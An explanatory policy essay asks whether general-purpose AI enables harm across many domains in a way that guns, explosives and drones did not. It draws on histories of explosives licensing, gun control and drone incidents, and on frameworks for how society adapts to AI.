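# AI as a general-purpose enabler of harm, compared with guns, explosives, drones and malware

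## The claim and its terms

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) is software that can do many kinds of tasks. One model can write computer code, explain a laboratory method, translate a contract and draft a persuasive letter. This breadth makes AI useful but also hard to classify alongside the dangerous inventions that societies already know how to handle. Guns, explosives, drones and malware (software written to damage computers or break into them) each prompted their own laws, equipment and specialist services. Researchers and policymakers disagree about whether addressing one danger at a time can also work for AI.

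The claim is that AI is a general-purpose harm enabler, meaning a technology whose improvement makes harm easier in several fields at once, and that guns, explosives, drones and malware were not. The argument, in its strongest form, is that each of the older technologies did harm in mainly one way. A gun fires a projectile, and a better gun fires it further or faster, which doesn't help a forger or a poisoner. Because the mechanism stayed the same, specialists could study it, and an advance in one technology didn't add to the work of people guarding against the others. A new rifle, for example, gave network defenders nothing extra to do. With AI, the skills that make a model better at ordinary work (reasoning, writing, programming, keeping to a long plan) are also used in computer intrusion, fraud, propaganda and the design of pathogens. A developer who improves those skills for paying customers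 may create new work for network defenders, bank fraud teams, election officials and public health agencies in the same month. These groups don't choose the timing, they answer to different ministries and hold different legal powers, and some may learn of the change well after the others.

The claim depends on four assumptions, any of which could be false: that the older technologies each caused only one kind of harm, that AI's dangerous skills improve together, that those skills lead to harm outside the laboratory, and that defenders working separately cannot handle the combined load. It does not require AI to be deadlier than guns or equally good at every kind of harm.

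In *Converging Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, makes a short version of the claim, concluding that AI risk "does not sit within any single domain or threat actor". The conclusion came from workshops on biosecurity, cyber security, nuclear risk and military uses of AI, and more than 300 people attended the project's workshops. It is therefore a shared judgement among specialists, not a measured result. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, helped fund the work. The Federation also observed that these specialists think about risk in very different ways. Security officials ask about strategic stability, economic officials about competitiveness, and biosecurity experts about barriers to misuse. These differences matter if the groups have to respond together.

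The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan dispute the claim in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They treat AI as a "normal" general-purpose technology whose misuse societies can handle by strengthening defences in each field. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who praised their view in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) but asked what follows if it is wrong.

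### Harm domains and sectors

A harm domain is a kind of harm with its own mechanism and its own defenders, such as cyber attack, biological attack, fraud or manipulation. The division makes sense because defences differ between domains. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists protective measures for each domain. For biological attack, these include DNA synthesis screening (checking orders for made-to-order genetic material against dangerous sequences), early detection of outbreaks, and vaccine stockpiles. For cyber attack, they include stronger log-in checks, networks divided so that an intruder cannot move freely, and offline backups. For synthetic media, they include public education, detection software and corrections. A vaccine stockpile does not help a hospital that cannot open its files. Some measures apply across domains, including insurance,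 outside audits of AI systems and general emergency protocols, but most belong to one group of experts.

A sector, by contrast, is a part of the economy or government with its own regulator or responsible agency, such as banking, aviation or health. People often use the two words interchangeably, which hides most of the problem.

Ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, belongs to one harm domain, cyber attack. Yet in 2025 it struck 14 of the 16 sectors that the US government classes as critical infrastructure, according to an FBI official quoted by Martin Matishak in *FBI: Cyber fraud surges to $17.6 billion in losses*. Health care was hit hardest. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2026), citing the FBI's annual report, gives 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches in that sector, compared with 447 incidents of both kinds in financial services.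 These are counts of complaints, which Matishak notes capture only a small fraction of all ransomware, so they are better evidence of how widely the attacks spread than of how many there were. Hospitals and banks need much the same protection, but whether they get it depends on different officials with different rules.

Conversely, a single bank can face threats in several domains. Anneli Tuominen (2025), in *Improving banks' resilience to hybrid threats*, a speech by a member of the European Central Bank's Supervisory Board, expects AI tools to strengthen cyberattacks, deepfakes (fabricated recordings of real people) and phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or money). Disinformation can also frighten depositors into withdrawing their savings. During a power cut in southern Europe in April 2025, the EU's cyber security agency warned of social media posts about an alleged cyberattack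 on European banks. A false rumour of a cyberattack is a form of manipulation that patching servers cannot stop, so the bank has to reach its customers quickly with the truth. When the central bank tested how banks would cope with a severe cyber incident, many lacked well-developed plans for doing this. Tuominen thinks that neither banks nor their supervisors give disinformation enough attention. The warning is partly precautionary, since the deposit runs that European regulators feared after Russia's invasion of Ukraine did not happen.

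So a bank supervisor sees several mechanisms that can harm banks, while a ransomware specialist sees one mechanism that can harm every kind of institution. Shared technology also links institutions. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), in *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026), worry about "correlated failures". AI makes it cheaper to find a flaw in software that many institutions run, and attackers can then hit all of them at once. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) allows for both separate harms within particular domains and harms that cascade through society.

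### From a model to an injury

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from an AI system to its bad effects into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Following one attack through the steps helps show where these defenders can act. The paper's running example is spear phishing, in which the attacker writes a deceptive message for one particular recipient.

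Suppose a company trains a model that writes fluent, personal messages, which is the development stage. Diffusion happens when the model reaches users, through a website or as a file anyone can download. Use happens when a criminal has the model write messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer. One employee falls for a message, and the criminal gets into the manufacturer's confidential files. This is the initial harm, an event that would leave somebody worse off if nobody stepped in. The impact comes when the criminal sells the documents to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die as a result.

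Bernardi and colleagues call measures at the first two steps capability-modifying interventions, because they change which AI capabilities exist or who can use them. The developer might decline to build a risky capability, train the model to refuse harmful requests, release it in stages, or close abusers' accounts. Measures at the later steps are called adaptation. These are changes in the rest of society that reduce harm, assuming that the capability exists and has spread. There are three kinds of adaptation, one for each remaining step.

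- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. The arms manufacturer can keep the names and contact details of its staff out of reach, and the state can make punishment credible.
- Defence accepts that the messages will arrive and tries to make them fail. Staff can learn to recognise phishing, email software can flag suspicious messages, and the company can limit its most sensitive files to a few people who need a colleague's approval to open them.
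- Remedy accepts that the criminal got in. If the company has planted false documents among the real ones, the buyer cannot be sure what the purchase is worth. Governments can also make it less attractive for employees with unwritten know-how to go and work for that buyer.

Some of the responses to AI-written phishing depend on the criminal's motive. In *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language companion essay, the phishing serves a financial scam. Spam filters and public awareness still work as defences, but the remedy is now insurance or compensation for the victims rather than counter-intelligence, even though the same model wrote the same sort of message.

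The framework lists options. Bernardi and colleagues say they do not rank the threats or vouch for the measures, so the framework cannot show that adaptation will be enough. It fits an older formula that the Federation of American Scientists borrows from national security planning: risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Avoidance mainly lowers threat, defence lowers vulnerability, and remedy lowers consequence. AI may raise all three, and because the factors multiply, modest rises in each would produce a large rise in risk. If the formula is taken literally, a 20 per cent rise in each factor would increase risk by about 73 per cent.

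Intervening at the first two steps is attractive because withholding a dangerous model protects against both phishing and pathogen design, whereas a spam filter protects only against spam. Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons why this is not enough. First, training becomes cheaper. The computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model of 2020, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024 at least 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3 used. Second, safeguards fail, since users can word prompts to get around them, thieves can steal models, and anyone with a downloaded copy can often remove the safeguards at little cost. Third, restrictions also block legitimate uses. A model that refuses to discuss virology, for example, is of little use to a medical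 student. By 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the most capable models and those open to everyone at a few months.

*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* recounts an earlier success of adaptation, in which road deaths began to fall around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks to seatbelts, airbags, enforced speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving. This is encouraging about adaptation in general, but less so about adapting to a general-purpose enabler of harm, because road crashes are a single mechanism that engineers had decades to work on. It is also fair to worry that talk of adaptation excuses developers and leaves schools and hospitals to pay. Bernardi and colleagues anticipate this worry and insist that adaptation should not give developers free rein to take risks.

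### Resilience and chokepoints

Writers on AI use "resilience" loosely. Bernardi and colleagues mean the capacity to adapt, which they define as the ability to repeatedly spot risks, choose responses, carry them out and check whether they worked. Bengio and colleagues mean the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. The IMF stresses the practical tasks of keeping a breach from spreading and restoring service fast. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) notes a tension between coping, which preserves a system as it was, and adapting, which may mean replacing it. A bank that restores its old software from a backup after an attack has coped, but it is still open to the same attack. Resilience in the full sense is a society's capacity to adapt to harm, withstand it and recover from it. There is little evidence that particular measures achieve this against AI,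 and Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts as uneven and largely untested.

A chokepoint is a step that most harmful uses must pass through and that defenders can watch or control. In a classic study of junk email, *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis, Enright and colleagues collected three months of spam, traced the websites it advertised and made more than 100 purchases to see where the money went. They found that a handful of banks handled payment for 95 per cent of the medicines, replica goods and software on offer. Contacting those banks is much easier than filtering all the spam. But this chokepoint exists only because these spammers have to sell something to strangers. A thief who sells weapon designs to a foreign state needs no card payments, and a propagandist may need no payment at all.

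Chokepoints tend to be specific to a domain. In biology they include the companies that synthesise DNA and the suppliers of specialised equipment. The only step common to every AI-assisted attack is access to a capable model. Kapoor and Narayanan think a policy that relies solely on restricting that access is brittle, because a single breakthrough that makes training cheap could undo it.

### Four questions for every case

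With these terms in hand, one can compare things as unlike as a rifle and a language model by asking the same questions of each:

1. By what mechanism does it do harm?
2. How many harm domains does it reach?
3. What chokepoint do defenders use?
4. Who is responsible for the defence?

Nuclear weapons are an unusually clear case. They harm by explosion and its after-effects, and they belong to one domain. The chokepoint is enriched uranium, which is hard to make and hard to do without. Responsibility rests with governments under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and with the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Controlling these weapons has still been difficult. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, it has involved decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

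The answers are messier for an AI model. Its mechanism and chokepoint depend on what the user is trying to do, and so does the list of parties who share responsibility. In the spear-phishing case, they include the model's developer, an email provider, the arms manufacturer, the police and a counter-intelligence service. If somebody used the same model to help make a pathogen, they would include the same developer, DNA suppliers, laboratories and public health agencies.

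## Guns and explosives

The four questions have clearer answers for explosives and guns than for an AI model. An explosive injures by blast and flying fragments, a gun injures with a projectile, and both are physical objects that someone has to make, move and store. Governments have worked to control such objects for well over a century, with very unequal results. In the United States, explosions now kill a few dozen people a year, while guns kill tens of thousands.

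### Dynamite and the first controls

Alfred Nobel, a Swedish chemist, patented dynamite in 1867 as a safer way to blast rock than liquid nitroglycerine. Miners and railway builders were eager to have it, but armies had little use for it because it was too unstable for artillery. Revolutionaries used it in ways that neither Nobel nor the generals had planned. In 1881 the Russian group People's Will killed Tsar Alexander II with a dynamite bomb. The Fenians, Irish republicans with strong support in the United States, liked dynamite because it was cheap and easy to make. History Ireland's *‘Scientific warfare or the quickest way to liberate Ireland’* explains that they would no longer have to rely on foreign powers for weapons.

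In *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin treats dynamite as the model of an "open" technological revolution, in which dangerous new technologies spread through ordinary trade and anybody can buy and tinker with them. In a "closed" revolution, such as the one that produced radar and nuclear weapons, a scientific or military elite keeps control because the technology is costly, difficult and secret. Cronin developed the idea in her book *Power to the People*, which Law, Avant and colleagues discuss at length in *Roundtable XII-14* (2021). Nobel tried to keep control of dynamite through patents and his own factories abroad, but competitors copied it in as many as 125 varieties. Governments hesitated to restrict it because industry wanted it so much.

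*Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020) reports that the vast majority of the 1,291 bombings in Cronin's data happened within 150 miles of a factory making high explosives. This suggests that the supply of explosives, and not only radical ideas, helped bombing spread around the world. But the pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because manufacturers presumably built near mines, railways and industrial towns, where labour conflict was also fierce.

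Outside Russia, anarchist bombs, guns and daggers killed at least 160 people and injured about 500 between 1880 and 1914, according to Jensen (2009) in *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s*. That toll was small by later standards. In Russia, political killers murdered some 4,000 people in 1906 and 1907, after the revolution of 1905 had broken the state's authority. Russians had access to much the same weapons as everyone else, so the difference must have been mostly political.

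Britain already had an explosives law when the bombings began. Parliament passed the Explosives Act in June 1875, eight months after a barge carrying gunpowder blew up on a London canal, and its main concern was accidents. The Act covers making, keeping, selling, carrying and importing explosives, including dynamite (Irish Statute Book, *Explosives Act, 1875*). It focused on factories and warehouses and placed almost no restrictions on small buyers. The Home Secretary, Sir William Harcourt, told the Commons in May 1883 that anyone could keep 15 pounds of dynamite, so ten conspirators could lawfully hold 150 pounds between them (Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates).

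By April 1883 the Fenians had been bombing British cities for two years. On 5 April police in Birmingham seized explosives at a shop whose tenant had set up as a paperhanger and oil seller. The Liverpool Mercury's *The Dynamite Plot* reported the raid the next day. Four days after the raid, both Houses of Parliament passed a new explosives bill in a single night. The Spectator's *News of the Week* noted that hardly anyone in the Commons challenged the bill, although it put the burden of proof on the accused.

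Under the UK's *Explosive Substances Act 1883*, a person who maliciously caused a dangerous explosion could go to prison for life even if nobody was hurt. Having explosives in suspicious circumstances carried up to 14 years, unless the owner could show a lawful purpose. The Act also defined an "explosive substance" to include the materials for making one. In the debate recorded in Hansard, Lord Salisbury, who led the opposition in the Lords, objected that this covered sulphuric acid, alcohol, sawdust and the silver nitrate that photographers used. He called the bill the product of panic and wanted it to expire after a fixed time. The Lord Chancellor replied that if police could not act against people holding uncombined ingredients, "there might as well be no Bill at all". He thought honest owners would be safe because a prosecution needed both reasonable suspicion and the Attorney General's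 consent. Legislators have since had similar debates about other dangerous things made from ordinary materials.

Within weeks the government also required anyone storing dynamite to get a free certificate from the police or magistrates. This moved the point of control from the maker to the buyer. One MP asked whether sales had fallen by half in some mining districts. Harcourt answered that the complaints came almost entirely from manufacturers.

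British magistrates could not use the certificate to stop someone from buying explosives in New York. The Conversation's *The first bomb disposal expert* describes how a bomb exploded at Victoria Station in London in February 1884, and how a clerk found another, unexploded, at Charing Cross. Colonel Vivian Majendie, the government's explosives inspector, examined both and concluded that the clock parts and the dynamite were American. Detectives did at least learn from his forensic work where to look.

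Hammes, following Cronin, says that regulation reduced the bombing in Europe, and that in the United States, which failed to regulate, attacks continued until the country dealt with the grievances behind them. He counts 216 American bombings by anarchists and trade unionists between 1867 and 1934. That figure must leave out many bombings, since he also cites a newspaper report of one a month in Chicago alone in 1908.

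Jensen's history suggests otherwise. Germany, Austria and Belgium all passed explosives laws in the mid-1880s, but the 1890s were far more violent. He credits the later decline in France and Italy mainly to growing trade unions and to governments that stopped treating anarchists as a special menace, with some help from police intelligence. Heavy repression tended to provoke revenge. His account seems the stronger of the two because it also explains Spain, which passed special laws in 1894 and 1896 but kept suffering attacks. However, Jensen covers anarchist attacks with any weapon, so his account doesn't establish how many dynamite bombings the controls prevented.

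### From dynamite to its ingredients

The United States had no permanent national licensing of explosives until 1970, half a century after a bomb on Wall Street killed at least 30 people. Congress acted in response to what it called "bombing outrages" in the late 1960s, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Explosives Statutes*. Applicants for a licence had to show adequate storage, knowledge of local law and good character. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) ran a routine criminal check on them.

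Federal figures suggest that licensing helped reduce thefts of explosives but that bombers worked around it. The Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics (1996) shows that thefts fell from 327 in 1976 to 97 in 1995. Over the same period, bombings fell from 870 to a low of 575 in 1983, then climbed to 1,916 in 1994. Such a steep rise while thefts were falling means that most of the new bombers were not using stolen commercial explosives.

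Bombings are much rarer now, although the size of the fall is uncertain. ATF's *2024 Explosives Incident Report (EIR)* (2024) lists 353 bombings, and ATF's *2025 Explosives Incident Report (EIR)* (2025) lists 254. State and local police report voluntarily, and the definitions have changed since the 1990s. Arizona accounts for 91 of the 2025 bombings, probably more because of how it keeps records than because of its crime. The 2025 edition also describes the drop from the year before as 15 per cent, but the totals in the two editions give a drop of 28 per cent. Explosions of all kinds, including accidents, killed 35 people in 2024 and 38 in 2025.

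Dynamite has almost disappeared from records of explosions. Investigators logged 1,076 main charges between 2021 and 2025, of which only two were dynamite. Fireworks made up 362 and home-made explosives 86, and 415 were unknown. The licensing law can't explain all of the decline, because mining companies had meanwhile moved to cheaper blasting materials.

American law had the same weak point that the Lords had argued about in 1883. It covered explosives but not pure ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, or other chemicals that are not explosive by themselves, according to a study by the National Academies. In April 1995 Timothy McVeigh used a truck bomb based on ammonium nitrate to destroy a federal building in Oklahoma City, killing 168 people. Congress raised the penalties for explosives crimes the following year. The Department of Homeland Security did not begin requiring plants with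 large stocks of dangerous chemicals to secure them until 2007, and Congress let the programme's legal authority expire in July 2023. A separate 2007 law required the department to register buyers and sellers of ammonium nitrate, but it had still not finished the necessary rule when the programme lapsed.

European governments control homemade explosives by regulating the sale of their ingredients. The men who bombed London's transport system in July 2005 killed 52 people with explosives made from household and commercial chemicals. The European Union restricted sales of such chemicals in 2013 and tightened the rules in 2019. Members of the public may no longer buy the listed chemicals above certain concentrations, and sellers, including online marketplaces, must report suspicious purchases within 24 hours.

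Aviation needed other chokepoints because plastic explosives don't set off metal detectors. In December 1988, a bomb containing plastic explosive destroyed an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Under a 1991 treaty, manufacturers of plastic explosives add a chemical that dogs and machines can detect by its vapour. Home-made explosives don't contain this chemical, so airports still have to search bags.

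| Measure | Chokepoint | Attack or accident that came first | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Explosives Act, 1875 | Factories, warehouses and carriers | London canal explosion, 1874 | 8 months |
| British Act and certificates, 1883 | The buyer or holder | Fenian bombings from 1881 | 2 years |
| US licensing, 1970 | Dealers and buyers | Wall Street bomb, 1920 | 50 years |
| Treaty on marking plastic explosives, 1991 | The manufacturer | Lockerbie, 1988 | 2 years, and 7 more before it took effect |
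| US order to screen all checked bags, 2001 | The airport | Airliner bombing over Colorado, 1955 | 46 years |
| US chemical-plant rules, 2007 | Bulk stocks of chemicals | Oklahoma City, 1995 | 12 years (lapsed in 2023) |
| EU rules on ingredients, 2019 | The retailer | London, 2005 | 14 years (8 to the first version) |

Governments acted quickly when the burden fell on a few manufacturers or when a foreign conspiracy had frightened Parliament, and slowly when new rules would inconvenience farmers, miners or airline passengers. Ignorance doesn't seem to explain the long delays, since everybody knew after 1920 that dynamite could kill a crowd.

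American legislators also considered restricting information. After the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version Congress passed in 1999 punishes only people who knowingly help a crime by giving instructions. Kapoor and Narayanan retell this episode in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay as a warning against restricting a technology because of what some users might do with it. The narrower law did have a downside. Hammes notes that the brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon in 2013 followed instructions from an al-Qaeda online magazine. But bombings in the United States are far below their 1994 peak, even though anyone with a computer could find a recipe for most of the period since then, so a lack of instructions was evidently not what held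 most people back.

### Guns and the licensed dealer

American gun law relies on the maker and the dealer. In 1934, five years after gangsters killed seven men in Chicago's St Valentine's Day massacre, Congress made owners of machine guns and sawn-off shotguns register them and pay a $200 tax. In 1968, five years after Lee Harvey Oswald killed President Kennedy with a rifle bought by mail order, it required a serial number on every new gun, tightened the licensing of dealers and stopped most mail-order sales across state lines. The Brady Act of 1993 added a background check on the buyer, 12 years after a gunman wounded President Reagan and his press secretary, James Brady. Federal law still doesn't require private individuals who occasionally sell a gun to run the check.

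Watching this chokepoint is a large job, since there were 128,690 federal firearms licensees in 2024, according to *BATFE’s 2024 ‘Fact Sheet’ Released* (2025), a post on the gun-rights site Bearing Arms. Smoking Gun, which is critical of the gun industry, complains in *Trump’s ATF Boasts of Wins After Shift in Priorities* that ATF, the agency that inspects licensees, no longer concentrates on overseeing dealers. ATF describes the change as a renewed focus on violent crime and on the illegal supply of guns to criminal groups.

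Guns killed 46,728 people in the United States in 2023, by the count of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention:

- 27,300 were suicides.
- 17,927 were homicides.
- 604 were shootings by police.
- 463 were accidents.
- In 434 cases officials could not determine the intent.

Homicides have fallen since. The shootings that dominate the news are a small part of the total. WaterISAC's *Active Shooter Incidents in the United States in 2025* (2026) reports that the FBI counted 34 "active shooter" incidents in 2025, up from 24 in 2024. Extremist attacks of every kind killed 50 people in 2025.

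Guns have one mechanism and a known supply chain, and are subject to laws going back to 1934, yet they still kill more Americans than road crashes do. A society can fail to adapt even to a weapon that is confined to one domain.

Supplier controls work less well on guns than on explosives, partly because guns last. Dynamite is used up in one explosion, so the next bomber has to go back to a supplier, and supplier controls get another chance to stop the attack. A gun can stay in circulation for a century. American civilians own roughly 400 million guns, and background checks on new sales cover only a small fraction of that stock each year. A downloaded AI model also lasts, and it is easier to copy than a gun.

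Australia dealt with the guns already in circulation. On 28 April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Twelve days later the federal, state and territory governments agreed to ban most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, register every gun and require owners to give a genuine reason for having one. The federal government then bought back about 650,000 weapons. In the 18 years up to Port Arthur, Australia had 13 shootings in which at least five victims died, and in the two decades afterwards it had none. Gun deaths were already falling before 1996, so the reforms' effect on ordinary murder and suicide is harder to establish. But in December 2025 two gunmen, one of whom held a gun licence, killed 15 people at Bondi Beach in Sydney.

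Australia and the United States were both dealing with guns, but they differed in how many there were, how much their owners could resist, and whether the government was willing to take guns away.

Metal detectors keep guns out of particular places without restricting who can own them. American airports began screening every passenger in January 1973, five years after a wave of hijackings started. Hijackers seized or tried to seize American airliners more than two dozen times in 1972, but made only a handful of attempts in 1973. Screening was not the only cause of the decline, because the United States and Cuba agreed in February 1973 to punish or return hijackers, many of whom had been heading for Havana. Metal detectors are still one of the less expensive successes in the history of gun control. But no one has found a practical way to use them in every home, where many of the suicides and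 domestic killings happen.

People can avoid gun dealers by making their own guns. In June 2013 a man in Santa Monica, California, killed five people, using a rifle he had put together from parts. Companies were soon selling kits for guns without serial numbers, often called ghost guns. Police sent about 1,600 such guns to the federal government for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. In 2022 the federal firearms agency, ATF, decided that the more complete kits count as firearms, so sellers must get a licence, stamp a serial number and check the buyer. The Supreme Court upheld that rule by seven votes to two in March 2025. The rule does much less about people who print the main parts at home from a file. Strict national controls don't remove the problem either. Japan has such controls, but the man who shot its former prime minister Shinzo Abe in 2022 had built the gun himself.

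Sometimes a government is the supplier. The Soviet Union adopted the AK-47 rifle in the late 1940s and kept it secret for years, refusing to send it even to its North Korean allies. Outsiders first saw it in large numbers when Soviet troops put down the Hungarian uprising of 1956. Under Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leadership began using the rifle to win allies and earn money, and factories in China, Egypt, Poland and East Germany were soon making it. In Cronin's terms, a change of policy rather than a change in the rifle had turned a closed technology into an open one.

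Cronin thinks the Kalashnikov had large effects. According to the Correlates of War Project, an academic database, rebels won 34.9 per cent of their wars between 1900 and 1949 and 55 per cent after 1950. She warns that the rifle was only one cause. In the same decades the European empires collapsed and the superpowers gave insurgents a great deal of money, and either of these could account for much of the rise.

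### One mechanism, many uses

The claim about AI assumes that each older weapon stayed within one harm domain. This is true if a domain is defined by its mechanism, since a bullet does the same thing to a body whether a robber, a soldier or somebody in despair fires it. The assumption holds less well if each domain must also have its own defenders. Relatives and doctors are best placed to prevent a gun suicide, while banks, bodyguards, airlines and armies each deal with guns in their own way. The Colorado bombing of 1955 was partly an insurance crime. Jack Gilbert Graham took out cover on his mother's life before he hid dynamite in her suitcase, and the bomb killed her and 43 other people.

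An advance in guns or explosives could therefore create work for several institutions at once, an effect that is said to be peculiar to AI. Dynamite gave new work to mine inspectors and magistrates, created the trade of bomb disposal and, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out, helped to expand FBI surveillance. Anarchist attacks, whatever the weapon, changed how states guard their leaders, which Jensen calls a virtual revolution. The US Secret Service took over the full-time protection of the president in 1902, after an anarchist killed President McKinley, and Italy formed a special police unit for its king.

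The contrast with AI still holds, but it is weaker. All of this work concerned physical violence, and the institutions could borrow from one another. A serial number helps detectives trace a gun used in either a robbery or an assassination, and a dog trained to detect explosives can work at a stadium or an airport.

The shared defences against guns and explosives seem to have depended on some feature of the weapon or its supply that attackers could not easily avoid. A shared mechanism of harm makes such a feature more likely but does not guarantee it. Metal detectors work because guns contain metal, which has nothing to do with how they wound. Plastic explosives kill by blast, as dynamite does, but after the Lockerbie bombing they had to be given an artificial smell so that detectors could find them reliably. Licensing works when buyers depend on a few manufacturers, but it failed against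 fertiliser bombs even though they produce the same kind of explosion.

Attackers can also switch to a weapon that controls on guns and explosives don't cover. Firearms featured in 69 per cent of the extremist attacks and plots covered by WaterISAC's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the U.S*, which summarises a count by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. Yet one man caused a large share of the year's deaths when he drove a vehicle into a New Year's crowd in New Orleans and killed 14 people. Barriers and bodyguards protect against a wider range of attacks than dealer licensing does, because they guard the target largely regardless of the weapon.

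Cronin attributes the spread of some weapons mainly to the qualities that terrorists and insurgents look for, and gives little weight to how the weapons work. They want a weapon that is accessible, cheap, simple, easy to carry and hide, effective, useful in many settings and rich in symbolism, preferably one that combines with other new technologies. Deborah Avant, one of her reviewers in the roundtable by Law and colleagues, objects that almost every item on the list also describes a good consumer product, so a rule aimed at those qualities would restrict useful inventions too. Avant asks why the book concentrates on dynamite and the Kalashnikov, and says it relies too heavily on the idea of the state as protector, since governments also use new technology to do harm.

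Cronin replies that she never meant to take a random sample. She wanted to know why two weapons had such outsized effects, and she did examine rivals that failed to catch on, such as guncotton and gelignite. On state violence, she points to passages on massacres and repression and says her subject was violence from below. Her answer on selection is reasonable, but a study built around two famous successes can only show how a dangerous technology spreads once it has caught on. It can't show how often such technologies catch on, which anyone extrapolating to AI would want to know.

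Another reviewer, Jennifer Spindel, thinks political and social context is sometimes missing from Cronin's later chapters. The book does not explain why particular ideologies took hold when they did. This fits Jensen's finding that the same weapons led to a problem that faded in Italy but lasted in Spain.

Randall Law, who introduces the roundtable, argues that AI, 3D printers and drones are the dynamite of the twenty-first century, "in both their promise and their peril". This is nearly the opposite of the claim that AI is a new kind of danger. The comparison holds for access, since dynamite and AI are both commercial products that spread faster than the state can react, and most of their users are harmless. It is weaker on breadth, for the reasons above. Spindel adds that defenders now have an advantage, because the maker of a connected product can stay involved long after the sale, whereas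 Nobel collected no information on the people who used dynamite in attacks. An AI company has this advantage when it runs a model on its own computers, but loses it once it releases the model as a file.

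## Drones

A consumer drone is a small remote-controlled aircraft, usually with four rotors, a camera and satellite navigation. By 2019, a drone that flew reliably outdoors cost less than £100 in Britain. The UK government's *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Strategy* (2019) said a buyer could learn to fly one in a few minutes.

Most misuse of drones starts with someone flying a camera or a light load over a barrier while standing safely on the other side. Prisons, airports, stadiums and army posts had all relied on fences and gates, and cheap drones got past all of them within a few years. Drones therefore only partly fit the claim that each older technology made work for one set of defenders, because the same mechanism made work for groups with little else in common.

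### From Mosul to the World Cup

Islamic State, the jihadist group that once held much of northern Iraq and eastern Syria, turned shop-bought drones into weapons. In October 2016 a bomb hidden inside one of its drones killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it. Within months the group was fitting ordinary quadcopters with a plastic tube and a small motor that released a grenade. Rassler (2018) reports in *The Islamic State and Drones* that there were between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month across Iraq and Syria in spring 2017, during the battle for Mosul. An American general recalled that 70 drones flew within 24 hours and nearly halted the Iraqi advance, because the troops had only small arms to fire at them.

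Military officials believed that these bombs killed more than a dozen people in all, a small number for a battle of that size. They wounded many more, and one surgeon in Mosul estimated that his hospital was receiving at least ten victims a day. Drone pilots also guided suicide drivers through the streets by radio or phone.

Islamic State and its agents bought drones and parts from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries, partly through front companies that two Bangladeshi brothers ran. The group could order by post, whereas the dynamite bombers of the nineteenth century had mostly struck near a dynamite factory. In September 2017 observers reported only seven sightings of its drones. By then the group had lost Mosul and its workshops there, which probably did more to end the drone bombing than any anti-drone equipment.

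Smuggling has lasted longer. In July 2015 a drone dropped tobacco, cannabis and heroin into the yard of an Ohio prison and started a fight among the inmates. Prisons in England and Wales recorded 284 drone incidents in 2016. Unmanned Airspace's *UK Prison Services records 43 per cent annual increase in drone incidents* reports 1,712 in the year to March 2025, up 43 per cent on the year before. A justice minister warned that some of the increase may come from better record-keeping, in an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Prisons* (2025). The current official series starts only in 2020, so the 2016 figure may not be strictly comparable. In June 2026 American prosecutors charged 12 people with flying contraband into 10 federal prisons around the country, according to ABC News's *12 charged with allegedly using drones to smuggle contraband into prisons* (2026).

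Gatwick Airport, near London, shut its runway on 19 December 2018 after people reported seeing drones over the airfield. According to BBC News' *Gatwick Airport drone attack*, flights stopped for 30 hours, which disrupted about 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers. Police collected 129 reports, 109 of them from witnesses they considered credible, and ruled out 96 people of interest, but never found a culprit. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) reported that a senior detective told reporters that week that some witnesses might have been mistaken, although the police later concluded that two drones had been flying at once. Nothing was hit, and no payload was needed to cause the disruption, because the airport could not establish that it was safe to reopen.

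European airports had the same difficulty in 2025. On 22 September, Copenhagen Airport closed for nearly four hours after drone sightings, and Oslo's airport closed for about three hours the same night. Munich stopped flights on two successive nights in early October, and Brussels also stopped flights in November. Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, called the Copenhagen incident the most serious attack yet on the country's critical infrastructure and would not rule out Russian involvement. The authorities published no proof of who was responsible. Some of the sightings elsewhere that autumn turned out to be stars or ordinary aircraft. Airport managers tend to close runways even when the evidence is weak, because ignoring a real drone could endanger an airliner.

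The closures continued in 2026. Luxembourg's only international airport stopped flights for several hours on 18 September, as Meduza reported in *Luxembourg’s only airport halted flights for hours after ‘unauthorized drones’ were detected* (2026), and closed again three days later. In the United States, federal agencies recorded more than 600 drone flights into restricted airspace around football World Cup venues by 20 June, nine days into the tournament, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule on How Local Law Enforcement Can Take Down Drones* (2026). Many of these pilots were presumably spectators who wanted a good picture, but security staff had to take each flight seriously.

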